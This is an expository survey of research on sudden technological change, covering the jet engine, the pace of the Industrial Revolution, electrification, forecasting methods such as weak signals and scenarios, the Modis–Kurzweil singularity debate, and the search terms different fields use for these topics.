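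In *Jet Propulsion for Airplanes*, an American government report of the early 1920s, Edgar Buckingham compared the propeller with a jet that burns fuel in compressed air. He calculated that the jet would need about four times as much fuel as a propeller at 250 miles per hour, and concluded that it could not compete at any speed engineers then expected. This conclusion depended on the speeds considered, and the comparison would come out differently at much higher ones.

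Several people developed the turbojet. According to How It Works' *How has the jet engine evolved?*, A. A. Griffith published an important paper in 1926 with a diagram of a turbine driving a propeller. Frank Whittle, a British pilot and engineer, submitted turbojet designs to the Air Ministry in 1929–30. The ministry rejected them over a mathematical error, and Whittle took out a patent. The German student Hans von Ohain began work in 1933 without knowing of Whittle's design. A German jet aircraft flew in August 1939 and a British one in May 1941.

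This case counts against using simultaneous invention as evidence of small steps, since Whittle and von Ohain independently made the same radical break. It also shows that some people can foresee a discontinuity, even if it can't be predicted from a graph of past performance. But Constant studied a prediction that turned out to be right. Engineers have also predicted limits that they later found ways around, as with several forecasts that Moore's law was about to end. To know how well presumptive anomalies predict the future, we would need to count the mistaken ones too.

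### How fast the Industrial Revolution was

Historians usually date the British Industrial Revolution from about 1760 to 1830. In *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), the economist Walt Rostow compared it to an aircraft taking off. He placed Britain's take-off between 1783 and 1802 and thought it required investment to rise from about 5% of national income to more than 10%. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole's estimates of national income, from the 1960s, also seemed to show a sudden acceleration. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised the growth figures sharply downward in the 1980s.

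Mokyr compares the estimates, given here as annual growth rates.

| Period | Income per person (Deane and Cole) | Income per person (Crafts) | Industrial output (Deane and Cole) | Industrial output (Crafts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.44% | 0.3% | 0.74% | 0.62% |
| 1760–1800 | 0.52% | 0.17% | 1.24% | 1.96% |
| 1800–1830 | 1.61% | 0.52% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| 1830–1870 | 1.98% | 1.98% | 2.9% | not given |

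Income per person almost doubled between 1760 and 1830 at Deane and Cole's rates, but rose by only a quarter at Crafts's. The two series match after 1830, so the revision moved most of the acceleration later.

Much of the disagreement is about cotton, which grew far faster than anything else. Cotton output rose by 7.57% a year from 1760 to 1800, multiplying about 18 times, while leather output rose by 0.57% a year. The larger cotton's share of the economy, the faster total growth must have been. Javier Cuenca argued that cotton prices had fallen more than Crafts and Harley assumed, so output had risen more. His figures raise estimated economic growth for 1760–1801 from 1% a year to about 1.4%. Since the population grew by about 40% in that time, income per person would have risen by about 6% at the lower rate and 25% at the higher one. Crafts and Harley replied that Cuenca's prices would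 make cotton implausibly important in 1770.

Mokyr uses a simple calculation to explain why national growth could stay low for so long despite dramatic change in a few industries. In his example, a modern sector starts with 10% of output and grows by 4% a year, while the traditional sector grows by 1%.

| Year | Modern sector's share of output | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.3% |
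| 30 | 21% | 1.6% |
| 50 | 33% | 2.0% |
| 74 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 69% | 3.1% |

The whole economy speeds up although neither sector does, as in Hanson's plain sum of growth modes. Mokyr concludes that the sudden take-off Rostow imagined is mathematically impossible, but this conclusion depends on how fast the modern sector grows. If its output doubled every year, it would overtake the traditional sector in little more than three years. The calculation explains why British growth was gradual, but it would not apply to a technology that spread much faster than cotton mills did.

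In *Rehabilitating the industrial revolution* (1992), Berg and Hudson thought the reaction against the idea of sudden change had gone too far. They argued that dividing the economy into modern and traditional sectors is misleading, because craftsmen and small workshops innovated too. They also argued that national totals hide abrupt changes in particular regions and poorly capture the work of women and children. Peter Temin supported part of this case with trade figures showing that Britain successfully exported many older products, such as glass, soap and buttons. This suggests that technology was improving well beyond cotton and iron, though exports are only indirect evidence.

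The dispute continued in Berg and Hudson's *Growth and change* (1994), a comment on Crafts and Harley's view. The essay *Was the Industrial Revolution The Industrial Revolution?* says that the gradualists have since won. Most economic historians do now think that the growth of total output accelerated gradually. But the gradualists' victory was narrower than it sounds, because Crafts and Harley never denied that there had been "a genuine Industrial Revolution" in Britain's economic and social structure.

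### When productivity growth began

Rising output may come from more workers and machines or from better use of them. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, tried to measure the second of these, productivity, in England from 1250 to 1870. In its simplest form, their method uses this equation:

wage = (1 − α) × A × (land / labour)^α

A is productivity, and α (alpha) measures how strongly wages fall when more people work the same land. If α is 0.5, halving the number of workers raises wages by about 41%.

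The Black Death of 1348 suddenly killed a large part of the population for reasons that had nothing to do with wages, so the rise in wages that followed gives an estimate of α. Any later change in wages that population can't explain must come from productivity. In the 1630s, England had almost exactly the same population and real wages as in 1300, which implies that productivity had hardly changed. After that, population and real wages rose together.

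Bouscasse and colleagues concluded that English productivity didn't grow before 1600, then grew by about 2% per decade until 1800 and about 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. Growth would therefore have started more than 150 years before the conventional date of the Industrial Revolution. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues, however, estimated that British income per person had been rising slowly since 1270. In Gregory Clark's series, English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues estimated that it almost doubled between 1500 and 1850. Unified growth theory offers possible reasons for such an increase but can't establish when it began.

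The size of the second acceleration depends heavily on the model.

| Version of the model | Growth per decade, 1600–1800 | Growth per decade after 1810 |
|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 4% | 19% |
| Capital included | 3% | 16% |
| Capital included, and land can become less important | 2% | 5% |

England's population grew very fast after 1760. If land had mattered as much to production as before, wages should have fallen, but they rose. Either a huge jump in productivity or a reduced dependence on land could explain this. Bouscasse and colleagues preferred the second explanation because coal was replacing firewood and animals, which need forests and pasture. Coal provided half of the energy used in England and Wales in 1700 and 92% in 1850, while total energy consumption rose almost elevenfold.

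*When Did Growth Begin?* points out that the same change can be described as productivity growth or as structural change, depending on how detailed the model is. The change looks sudden if we count coal as part of productivity and fairly gradual if we don't. Even the paper's summary has changed with refinements to the model. The abstract quoted in a 2021 Marginal Revolution post of the same title gave productivity growth of 4% per decade up to 1810, followed by a "rapid acceleration". Another draft gave 3% up to 1760 and 6% afterwards, and the version published in 2025 gives 2% from 1600. All three versions put the start of growth at 1600, so that date is more secure than the rates.

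### General-purpose technologies and electrification

Some inventions matter mainly because of what people in other industries do with them. In 1995, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described these as general-purpose technologies, which many industries use, which keep improving, and which make further innovation in those industries more worthwhile. When electric motors improve, for instance, a furniture maker has more reason to design better machines around them, and those machines increase demand for motors. But the makers and users of a general-purpose technology each receive only part of the benefit of their own innovations, so both may invest too little and progress may be slower than it could be.

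Electrification shows how long such a process can take. Power companies opened their first stations in the early 1880s, and factories soon began to use electric motors. But in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light (8% in towns and cities), and electric motors provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Electricity took about two more decades to reach half of homes and provide half of factory power. By 1929, electric motors drove 78% of factory machinery.

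*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories changed between 1880 and 1930. At the start of this period, a steam engine or water wheel turned long shafts, and belts carried the power to each machine. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. This could save energy, but the work stayed much the same.

The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, and stop one without stopping the others. Factories no longer had to support heavy shafts, so builders could use lighter structures with a single floor. Devine considers the resulting gain in output per worker and per unit of capital more important than the energy saved. But achieving that gain often required a new building, and owners had little reason to abandon old ones that still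 made money.

Electric power was a sharp technical break, but American manufacturing productivity accelerated markedly only after the First World War, about four decades after the first power stations. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the acceleration to the new kind of electric factory. Paul David's *Computer and Dynamo* draws a parallel with computers, which had also improved very fast while measured productivity grew disappointingly slowly.

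The parallel is useful but needs care, because anyone can defend a disappointing technology by saying that its benefits are still to come. David's case is stronger because adoption rose steadily in the meantime and Devine shows how electricity changed the work. The category of general-purpose technology is also less clear than it seems. In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas used patent citations from the 1920s to test whether electricity qualified. They found that electrical inventions drew on a wide range of earlier work, but that later inventions in other fields cited them less than they cited other kinds of patents.

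### Measuring ideas and measuring output

In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), David Edgerton warned that histories of technology focus mostly on invention and neglect what people actually used. The German army of the Second World War, famous for its tanks and rockets, relied on hundreds of thousands of horses for transport. Steam engines, the symbol of the Industrial Revolution, were more important to Britain in 1900 than in 1800. A timeline of inventions therefore dates each technology to a time when it had little effect.

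Edgerton also insists that we compare a technology with its alternatives. Gilfillan made the same point in 1945, when he defined the effect of an invention as what people did with it minus what they would have done "without it, using its substitutes". By this standard, the first jet aircraft mattered less than their novelty suggests, because good piston-engined aircraft already existed.

Much of the dispute about the Industrial Revolution disappears once we separate ideas from output, because the revolution's starting date depends on which we measure.

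| Measure | When it clearly accelerated in Britain |
|---|---|
| Patents | Late 1750s |
| Output of cotton and iron | After 1760 |
| Industrial output as a whole | After 1760, and further after 1800 |
| Income per person, by Crafts's estimates | After 1800 at the earliest, and strongly only after 1830 |

Historians who study machines mostly use the first two measures and see a break, while those who study national income use the last and see a slow acceleration. Mokyr says no test could tell us which measure is the right one for the Industrial Revolution. As late as 1851, only about 27% of British workers were in industries that the new technology had directly affected, so the machines could be revolutionary even though most people's work had changed little.

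But a time lag can't explain everything. Water mills and the printing press were also macroinventions, yet Mokyr (2020), in *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation?*, notes that innovation before 1750, though plentiful, was too weak to raise very low growth rates much. In a survey of modern economic growth, Mokyr argues that the Industrial Revolution and what followed it changed how innovation happens. For most of history, innovation had been a by-product of ordinary work, with an occasional flash of insight. Then it became routine, partly because the Enlightenment encouraged people to collect knowledge and put it to practical use.

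If he is right, a single radical invention produces at most a jump, and a lasting change in the growth rate requires a change in how people invent. This makes the Industrial Revolution a closer precedent for recursive self-improvement than the steam engine alone, because an AI that did research would also change how invention happens. The precedent doesn't show how quickly output would respond. Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity would have missed electricity if someone had run them in 1900.

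## Discontinuity in futures research and technology forecasting

Forecasters, unlike historians, have to warn people about a discontinuity before it happens. Their simplest method is to extend a past trend, which works most of the time but fails when a warning would be most valuable. A forecaster who always did this would have missed every discontinuity that AI Impacts found.

The 1973 oil crisis made discontinuity a practical problem for companies. In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, the management scholar Ansoff (1975) wrote that most of the firms the crisis caught unprepared had modern forecasting and planning systems, whose absence people had blamed for earlier corporate crises. He compared the firms' experience to that of armies, which had long suffered surprise attacks.

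### Weak signals and gradual responses

Ansoff wanted companies to act on weak signals, early and vague signs of change that don't yet support a forecast. He described how knowledge of a threat develops in stages, which we can illustrate with a maker of light bulbs:

1. The company senses that something may change the lighting business.
2. It identifies the source, semiconductor research.
3. It can describe the threat, an LED lamp with a certain brightness and price.
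4. It knows how it could respond, for instance by building an LED factory.
5. It can estimate what the response would cost and earn.

Ordinary planning depends on estimates that are available only at the last stage, when it may be too late to respond. Ansoff proposed starting earlier with smaller steps. The company might first follow semiconductor research more closely, then avoid long contracts for glass and tungsten, and build a factory only once the threat is concrete. Leader to Leader's *Preparation, Not Prediction* (2026) describes Ansoff's aim as being ready to detect and respond to change. Ansoff (1980) also compared periodic planning with systems that respond to signals as they arrive.

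MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Vigilant Companies Gain an Edge in Turbulent Times* reports that General Electric, Philips and Sylvania were slow to see the full impact of LEDs, and that IBM failed to anticipate the rise of personal computers. It explains that weak signals often come from places managers aren't watching. This is plausible, but stories about missed signals leave out the equally faint signals that managers were right to ignore.

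False alarms are a serious problem even for a very good scanning team. Suppose five of 1,000 obscure technologies will cause a major break. If the team spots four of the five and wrongly flags only 5% of the others, its list will contain about 54 technologies, and 93% of the warnings will be false. Such a list can justify cheap precautions like Ansoff's first steps, but probably not building a new factory in response to each warning.

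*Revisiting Ansoff's weak signals*, a systematic review, found various definitions of the term and a lack of research on how to analyse signals after detecting them. It also discusses "filters", the biases a signal has to get past. For example, a junior engineer may notice a new technology but be unable to convince managers whose careers depend on the old one.

Robert Ayres, a physicist who turned to economics, proposed in his 1988 article "Barriers and Breakthroughs" that a technology's life cycle starts when a breakthrough gets past some barrier. In his model, progress is fast while there are many easy opportunities, then slows as the technology approaches the next barrier. A forecaster can therefore ask what is holding a technology back and who is trying to remove the obstacle. The propeller's loss of efficiency near the speed of sound was one such barrier. Engineers who knew about it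 could predict where to expect a break, but not when somebody would build a working jet engine.

### Wild cards and scenarios

A wild card is an unlikely event that would have a large impact. Futurists collect wild cards from experts, surveys and published speculation. John Petersen's *Out of the Blue* (1997) is a well-known collection. A planner can pick one, ask whether the organisation's plans would survive it, and work out which early signs to watch for.

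Single wild cards are almost impossible to check, because we learn very little when an unlikely event doesn't happen. A list is easier to check if its compilers give probabilities. Of 100 independent wild cards with a 1% chance each per year, about ten should happen within a decade. If none did, the compilers probably exaggerated the risks.

Scenarios put such events into longer stories. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) describes scenarios as stories of multiple futures, "from the expected to the wildcard". It traces the most popular technique to Pierre Wack's work at Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s. Planners using this technique choose two important uncertainties and combine two outcomes of each to get four scenarios.

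Wack described Shell's best-known exercise in a 1985 article in *Harvard Business Review*. His team first studied oil demand, reserves and the interests of the governments that controlled the oil. Some of these governments already earned more than they could usefully spend, so they had little reason to keep raising production. The team then asked what would have to happen for the industry's forecast of smooth growth to come true. The forecast required several "miracles" at once, including huge new discoveries, producers happy to use up their reserves for the benefit of consumers, and no serious disruptions even though spare capacity was disappearing.

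In 1972 the team presented managers with scenarios of both smooth growth and a supply crisis with much higher prices. The crisis came the next year. The case is impressive because the team had explained why smooth growth was unlikely. But a set of scenarios that includes both growth and crisis is hard to prove wrong, and the account comes from the man who led the work. The crisis was also political and economic rather than technological.

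According to Goeminne and Mutombo, in *The field of scenarios*, scenarios became popular with businesses again around the time of the oil shocks. Many of the studies that followed were less bold than Shell's. Philip van Notten examined how scenario studies treat discontinuity, both alone and with A. M. Sleegers and Marjolein van Asselt. Scenarios are in theory a good way to consider discontinuity, but according to van Notten (2005), in *Writing on the Wall*, they do not routinely do so. He thought that commissioning a study isn't enough, and that an organisation needs a "culture of curiosity" about the future.

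Part of the reason may be how futurists work. van Asselt, Mesman and van 't Klooster (2006) studied how professional futurists handle doubts about the future. They suggested that habits such as relying on experience may lead to "certainification", making uncertain claims look more solid than they are. Discontinuities are also easy to miss when they arise from a combination of unremarkable trends rather than a shock, as when gradual improvements in batteries, screens and mobile networks made smartphones possible.

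### Forecasting that never stops

Scenario studies usually end with a report, which soon becomes outdated. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) instead proposed a forecasting system that would run continuously. Two American defence offices had asked the council, which advises the government, how to get earlier warning of disruptive technologies.

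The council's committee defined a disruptive technology as an innovative technology that triggers "sudden and unexpected effects". This differs from Christensen's meaning, in which an initially inferior product wins over an established market. The committee's definition also makes the success of forecasting hard to measure, because a technology that everyone expected would no longer count as disruptive. The committee therefore valued forecasting for reducing surprise rather than for predicting accurately.

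The committee sorted existing methods into four groups: expert judgment, trend extrapolation, models, and scenarios or simulations. One of the oldest methods is Delphi, which the RAND Corporation developed after the Second World War. Experts typically answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The committee thought that no single method was best and that a good system would combine several.

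The National Research Council wanted the system to cover technologies that people rarely mention, since widely discussed ones are easy to find. It recommended including young researchers and people from many countries, because forecasters tend to consult established experts. The system would also need measurable warning signs. For example, a team worried about small drones might track battery weight and the price of autopilots, and alert officials when a hobbyist's drone could carry a kilogram for ten kilometres at a certain cost. The team would then compare its past warnings with what happened and improve its methods.

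The committee examined three existing systems, which it chose largely because they had many of the features it wanted:

- **TechCast**, an American website from 1998 that combines the judgments of technology experts
- **Delta Scan**, a British government project from 2005
- **X2**, an American system from 2007 that combines expert opinion with online games

It said these systems showed that ambitious forecasting "can help anticipate new technologies", but X2 had not yet produced enough data for a meaningful analysis. Such projects are also hard to keep going. *Popular Science* ran a market in which readers bet virtual money on future technologies. It had over 37,000 users at its peak but closed after about two years, whereas X2 was meant to identify changes over the next twenty years.

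### Technological surprise in war

The council's sponsors were concerned with military surprise, a problem much older than computers. The council's examples include the English longbow, the atomic bomb and Japan's Long Lance torpedo, whose range American officers badly underestimated in the Second World War. In 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the United States founded the agency now called DARPA to prevent further surprises of this kind.

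A technology can surprise an army without any jump in performance, because an enemy may keep it secret or find a new use for something ordinary. The sponsors recognised that many disruptive military technologies could come from civilian products. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) explained why even good information may not help. American intelligence had many signs of a Japanese attack, but they arrived amid a mass of irrelevant or misleading information, and the important ones were obvious only afterwards.

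Meir Finkel, an Israeli officer, concluded in *On Flexibility* (2011) that armies should rely less on predicting surprises and more on being able to recover from them. This is close to Ansoff's advice to companies. It is good advice when the initial surprise is survivable and there is time to adapt, but it would help little against the fastest versions of FOOM.

### Modis and Kurzweil on the singularity

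Futures researchers also disagree about whether technological change as a whole will keep accelerating. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects human and artificial intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), his theory is that each technology follows an S-curve, but another takes over when it levels off, and the resulting "cascade of S-curves" adds up to exponential growth.

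The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis thinks the whole cascade will level off too. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that every exponential trend in a real growth process is the early part of an S-curve, and tries to calculate how much growth remains. If x is the share of the ceiling that growth has reached, then

exponential / S-curve = 1/(1 − x)

At 13% of the ceiling, the exponential is 15% higher than the S-curve, which Modis considers a clear difference. At that point, the ceiling is between seven and eight times the current level. He argues that growth can't seriously affect society before it reaches roughly a tenth of its ceiling, though his lowest historical example is 7%. Once a trend matters to society, it should therefore have at most about a 14-fold increase left.

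At 0.1% of the ceiling, the two curves differ by only 0.1%, so nobody could tell from realistic data how far away the ceiling is. The limit comes from the assumption about social effects, not from the formula. Modis supports that assumption with a few cases and a comparison with tree seedlings. Computers already mattered a great deal to society in 1990, and their performance has since improved far more than 14-fold.

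His ceilings also depend heavily on the period he examines. When he fitted an S-curve to world population from 1900 to 2009, the curve stayed below ten billion up to 2100. When he used data from the time of Christ onward, the ceiling was 1.75 trillion, which he admitted was very uncertain.

Some of his other forecasts are specific enough to check.

| Modis's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| AIDS would level off at 2.3% of American deaths in the late 1990s (fitted to data up to 1988) | Its share levelled off at about that figure by 1995, then fell as treatment improved |
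| Internet use had reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72% of the population | More than nine in ten Americans now use the internet |
| Internet use outside the United States and the European Union would rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years | About two-thirds of the whole world was online by 2023 |
| New versions of Windows would replace each other faster and faster after Windows XP | Windows 10 had no successor for six years, longer than XP |

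The AIDS forecast shows that an S-curve can anticipate a slowdown. The internet forecasts failed because new users and uses kept the growth going. Modis did expect another wave, but only after about ten years of slow growth. Internet use instead grew quickly throughout that decade.

Modis's broadest argument, in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), uses 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. He treats them as equally important and assumes that each adds complexity in inverse proportion to the time until the next. An exponential curve through these values predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while an S-curve predicted the next two for 2033 and 2078. Modis says that nothing comparable to the internet or nuclear energy has happened since the 1990s, and concludes that complexity has peaked and change will slow.

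But he chooses the milestones himself, and someone else might include gene editing or large language models. The two curves fit the data about equally well except at the most recent point. In the exponential version, each gap between milestones is slightly less than half the one before, so infinitely many milestones would have happened by about 2021. Kurzweil used the same milestones to illustrate acceleration, but he never expected a singularity that early.

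Modis also cites support from "How Many Singularities Are Near and How Will They Disrupt Human History?", a 2011 paper by Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas. He says it studied profound changes in society over shorter periods and corroborated his conclusion that complexity will decrease. This support would be stronger if it came from performance data, because computing can progress quickly even as social upheavals become less frequent.

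In a reply published alongside Modis's chapter, Kurzweil says Modis measured the wrong things. The number of internet users has to level off because the population is limited, and transistors per chip describe only one way of building computers. He considers calculations per second per dollar a better measure, and it had grown at least exponentially for over a century as engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He thinks physical limits allow it to improve by a further factor of trillions.

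He adds that software improves too. In one production-planning problem, a calculation that would have taken 82 years in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, a speedup of roughly 43 million times. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

Both men accept that growth has limits but disagree about how far away those limits are. Vernor Vinge, who also replied to Modis, asked how much computing power and software would be needed for superhuman intelligence, and whether progress would get that far. This is a better question, because an S-curve rules out superhuman intelligence only if the curve levels off below that point. Kurzweil's evidence doesn't settle it either, because a few successful changes of computing technology don't guarantee the next one, and cheaper calculations are not the same as greater intelligence.

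### The record of forecasting breaks

People have also tried to predict discontinuities using growth curves that reach infinity at a finite date. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) notes that some researchers take such a date as a sign that growth must slow beforehand, while others expect a major transition. One curve for output per person reached infinity in 2005, close to the financial crisis of 2008, but the paper describes the match as essentially a coincidence. Because the date can be read as predicting either a slowdown or a transition, it is too easy to find an event that seems to fit.

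Tests of technology forecasts mostly cover expected progress rather than breaks in trends. In 2002 Richard Albright published an assessment of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had considered very likely in 1967. Judges thought fewer than half of the predictions were good and timely, compared with about 80% of those on computers and communications. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti later found that a group of forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 had been quite accurate. These results show that long-range forecasting can work, especially in a field with a strong and steady trend, but not that forecasters can tell when a trend is about to break.

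Horner, in *Googling the Future*, argues that better techniques and evidence cannot solve the problems of forecasting, and recommends "profound scepticism" towards futurism. This goes too far for technology forecasts in general, since Farmer and Lafond could estimate the typical errors of cost forecasts. Scepticism is more reasonable about forecasts of breaks in a trend, because the evidence on weak signals, wild cards and scenarios still consists mostly of individual successes and failures. A fair test of these methods would need a complete list of dated warnings, including false alarms, and a comparison with a forecast that the trend would continue.

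Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity*, suggests looking for the causes of acceleration instead of extrapolating from past growth. Most of the growth models he reviewed can produce radical growth from even slightly increasing returns, so he proposes watching for feedback loops in which each gain makes larger gains possible. Cunningham and colleagues made an early attempt to measure such a loop in AI research. Their result was uncertain, so this approach also needs better data, but researchers can repeat the measurement before an acceleration becomes obvious.

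## Search terms that find this work

Research on sudden or accelerating progress goes by at least a dozen names. Economists write about explosive growth, management scholars about technological discontinuities, historians about macroinventions, and defence analysts about technological surprise. Someone who searches for only one of these terms will mostly find one field's work, and may conclude that the other fields have never considered the question.

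### Why one keyword fails

People choose very different words even for the same simple thing. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) studied the words people chose spontaneously in five areas. At the time, computer users had to type the right word to open a file or run a command. In every area, two people had less than a 20% chance of preferring the same word.

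In one of the team's experiments, 48 secretarial and high-school students wrote instructions for a typist who had to correct a marked-up text. Two students used the same verb for a correction only 8% of the time. Each kind of correction came up twice, and the same student used the same verb both times in only 34% of cases. According to Furnas and colleagues, a computer that recognises only its designer's favourite word will therefore fail 80 to 90% of the time in many common situations.

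Their remedy was to let the computer accept many words for each thing. Durusau (2010), in *Topic Maps and the “Vocabulary Problem”*, quotes their estimate that listing these alternatives makes users three to five times as successful. Academic databases mostly hold the words authors chose, so the searcher has to supply the alternatives.

The 20% figure isn't an estimate for academic searches, because economists with the same training agree on terms much more often than students describing corrections do. But their agreement doesn't help an outsider who has never heard the terms.

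In *Finding Cultural Holes* (2014), Vilhena, Foster and colleagues measured how far vocabulary separates academic fields. They sorted papers from the digital library JSTOR into fields by which papers cite each other, counted how often each field uses each phrase, and used information theory to estimate how efficiently one field can communicate with another.

A code that gives common phrases short symbols illustrates the idea. Suppose researchers in a field use four phrases 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of the time. The best code for this field needs an average of 1.75 binary digits per phrase. A code designed for a field with these frequencies reversed would need 2.625 digits per phrase for the same text, so communication would be two-thirds as efficient, even though researchers in both fields know all four phrases.

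Vilhena and colleagues found that efficiency fell as fields got further apart in the citation network, at a rate that depended on the field. Jargon divided the ecological sciences, while the social sciences were "relatively integrated". This is encouraging because much of the relevant research is in economics and management. But the study covers only academic papers, so it doesn't measure the gap between these fields and the blogs that discuss FOOM.

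The gap between fields may also be growing. Berkes and Gaetani write that the reach of new scientific ideas has been narrowing. Martínez and Mammola, in *Specialized terminology limits the reach of new scientific knowledge*, blame jargon for limiting that reach, though jargon is probably not the only cause.

### How singularity writers overlooked growth models

Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011) complained in *The singularity as a phase transition* that models with a finite-time singularity had made "virtually no inroads" among people who think about a technological singularity. A finite-time singularity is the date at which a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity.

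They blamed a misunderstanding. In the appendix to his 2005 book, Ray Kurzweil derived formulas that allowed hyperbolic growth, but dismissed them because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. Yudkowsky was similarly incredulous when asked about the idea after a talk in 2007. Like Sandberg, Nagy and colleagues replied that such a trend must break down before it reaches infinity.

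They also thought the neglected models described Kurzweil's own subject well. They examined six long records of progress in storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which went back to the nineteenth century. All six showed growth faster than exponential. A hyperbola fitted the data better than Kurzweil's preferred curve in more than half the comparisons.

Their complaint is based on a few influential writers rather than a count of citations, and it was slightly too strong even in 2011. Sandberg had reviewed many growth models the year before, as they acknowledged, and Hanson is an economist. The gap has narrowed since then, because Roodman and Davidson have both used Kremer's model in their work for Open Philanthropy.

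The titles of four works that Nagy and colleagues recommended show why keywords would not have closed it:

- Meyer and Vallee, "The Dynamics of Long-Term Growth" (1975)
- Kremer, "Population Growth and Technological Change" (1993)
- Johansen and Sornette, "Finite-Time Singularity in the Dynamics of the World Population, Economic and Financial Indices" (2001)
- Bettencourt and colleagues, "Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities" (2007)

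A title search for "singularity" finds one of the four, and a title search for "hyperbolic" or "technological singularity" finds none. A title search for "growth" finds three, but also returns many unrelated papers about plants, children and tumours.

Some of the early work isn't in English. Roodman thinks François Meyer may have been the first to identify the acceleration of human history, in 1947. Meyer called it the *loi d'accélération évolutive* (law of evolutionary acceleration).

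### Terms by field

The table lists the terms each field uses, and one well-known work that a good search should find.

| Field | Claim studied | Terms used | Misleading terms | Landmark work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth theory | Growth can keep speeding up if a larger economy or population produces more ideas | explosive growth, increasing returns, scale effects | "Endogenous growth" mostly finds models of steady growth | Kremer |
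| Long-run data | The growth rate has risen with the size of the economy | hyperbolic growth, superexponential growth, finite-time singularity, growth mode | "Hyperbolic" also describes a type of geometry and a type of impatience | Roodman |
| Unified growth theory | Economies passed from stagnation to modern growth | growth regime, Malthusian stagnation, demographic transition | "Growth regime" is also a term for how crystals form | Galor and Weil |
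| Economics of AI | AI could speed up research or the whole economy | explosive growth, intelligence explosion, recursive self-improvement | "Singularity" also finds black holes | Erdil and Besiroglu |
| Innovation studies | A new design breaks with the old one and changes an industry | technological discontinuity, radical innovation, dominant design, competence-destroying | "Disruptive innovation" need not involve a jump in performance | Tushman and Anderson |
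| Studies of technology trends | Performance sometimes jumps above its trend | discontinuous progress, trend break, experience curve | "Discontinuity" is also part of the name of a statistical method | AI Impacts |
| History of technology | Some inventions are leaps | macroinvention, punctuated equilibrium, presumptive anomaly | "Revolution" also finds politics | Mokyr |
| Economic history | New technology changes growth, often after a delay | general-purpose technology, take-off, productivity surge | "Take-off" also finds aircraft and forecasts about AI | David and Wright |
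| Futures research | Rare events could overturn an organisation's plans | wild card, weak signal, strategic surprise | "Wild card" also finds sports tournaments | Ansoff |
| Defence forecasting | An unexpected technology could catch a country unprepared | technological surprise, disruptive technology | "Surprise" also finds psychology | National Research Council |

Several of these terms mean different things in different fields. In economic history, "take-off" usually refers to Rostow's account of how industrial growth began. AI researchers use it for the rise of AI systems from roughly human to superhuman ability. "Explosive growth" has a precise meaning in Davidson's report, but journalists use it for anything that grows fast. Econometricians call the prices in a financial bubble explosive.

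"Disruptive" is the most troublesome search term because it is so popular. The National Research Council says that disruptive technologies "need not be radical or novel" from an engineering point of view, and that many only cross a threshold in price or performance. But the National Academies' description of the council's follow-up report links the term to discontinuities in a technology's normal life cycle. A search for "disruptive technology" will therefore return work on both real jumps and cheap products that found new customers.

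General advice on searching can also keep people within one field. Information Today, a publisher for librarians and other information professionals, suggests "disruptive innovation", "digital disruption", "IT innovation", "business innovation" and "IT transformation" for researching disruptive technology. All five are business terms, so they are unlikely to lead anyone to Kremer or Mokyr.

Few people outside defence and intelligence use the term "technological surprise". New Space Economy's *Forecasting Disruptive Technologies and Anticipating Disruptive Innovation* (2026) uses it to describe what worried the sponsors of the council's first report. The term is useful for finding military studies, but most of them concern what an enemy might have rather than how fast technology improves.

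Two other literatures are worth searching separately. "Long waves" or "Kondratiev waves" are proposed economic cycles of about 50 years, which some economists attribute to successive groups of new technologies. "Technological transitions" are changes in a whole system, such as transport or energy, and usually take decades. Both terms concern changes of pace, but neither normally refers to a sudden jump.

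### Subject codes and library headings

Subject labels let people search for a topic regardless of the words an author used. Economists use JEL codes, named after the *Journal of Economic Literature*. Each code starts with a letter for a broad area, followed by two digits that each narrow it. The American Economic Association's *JEL Classification System / EconLit Subject Descriptors* explains the codes. The codes on Roodman's paper show that an author and a searcher might classify the same work differently.

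| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C13 | Statistical estimation |
| E10 | General models of the whole economy |
| N00 | Economic history |
| O11 | Macroeconomic analyses of economic development |
| O41 | Growth models with one, two or several sectors |

In the American Economic Association's *JEL Classification Codes Guide*, O3 covers innovation and technological change, and O4 covers economic growth. Somebody interested in sudden technological progress would probably start with O3, but that search would miss Roodman's paper, which has no O3 code. A search should include both O3 and O4, along with N1 for the history of growth and N7 for the history of technology, transport and energy. If the database matches codes exactly, the searcher should also select all the subcodes of O4, because Roodman's paper is coded O41.

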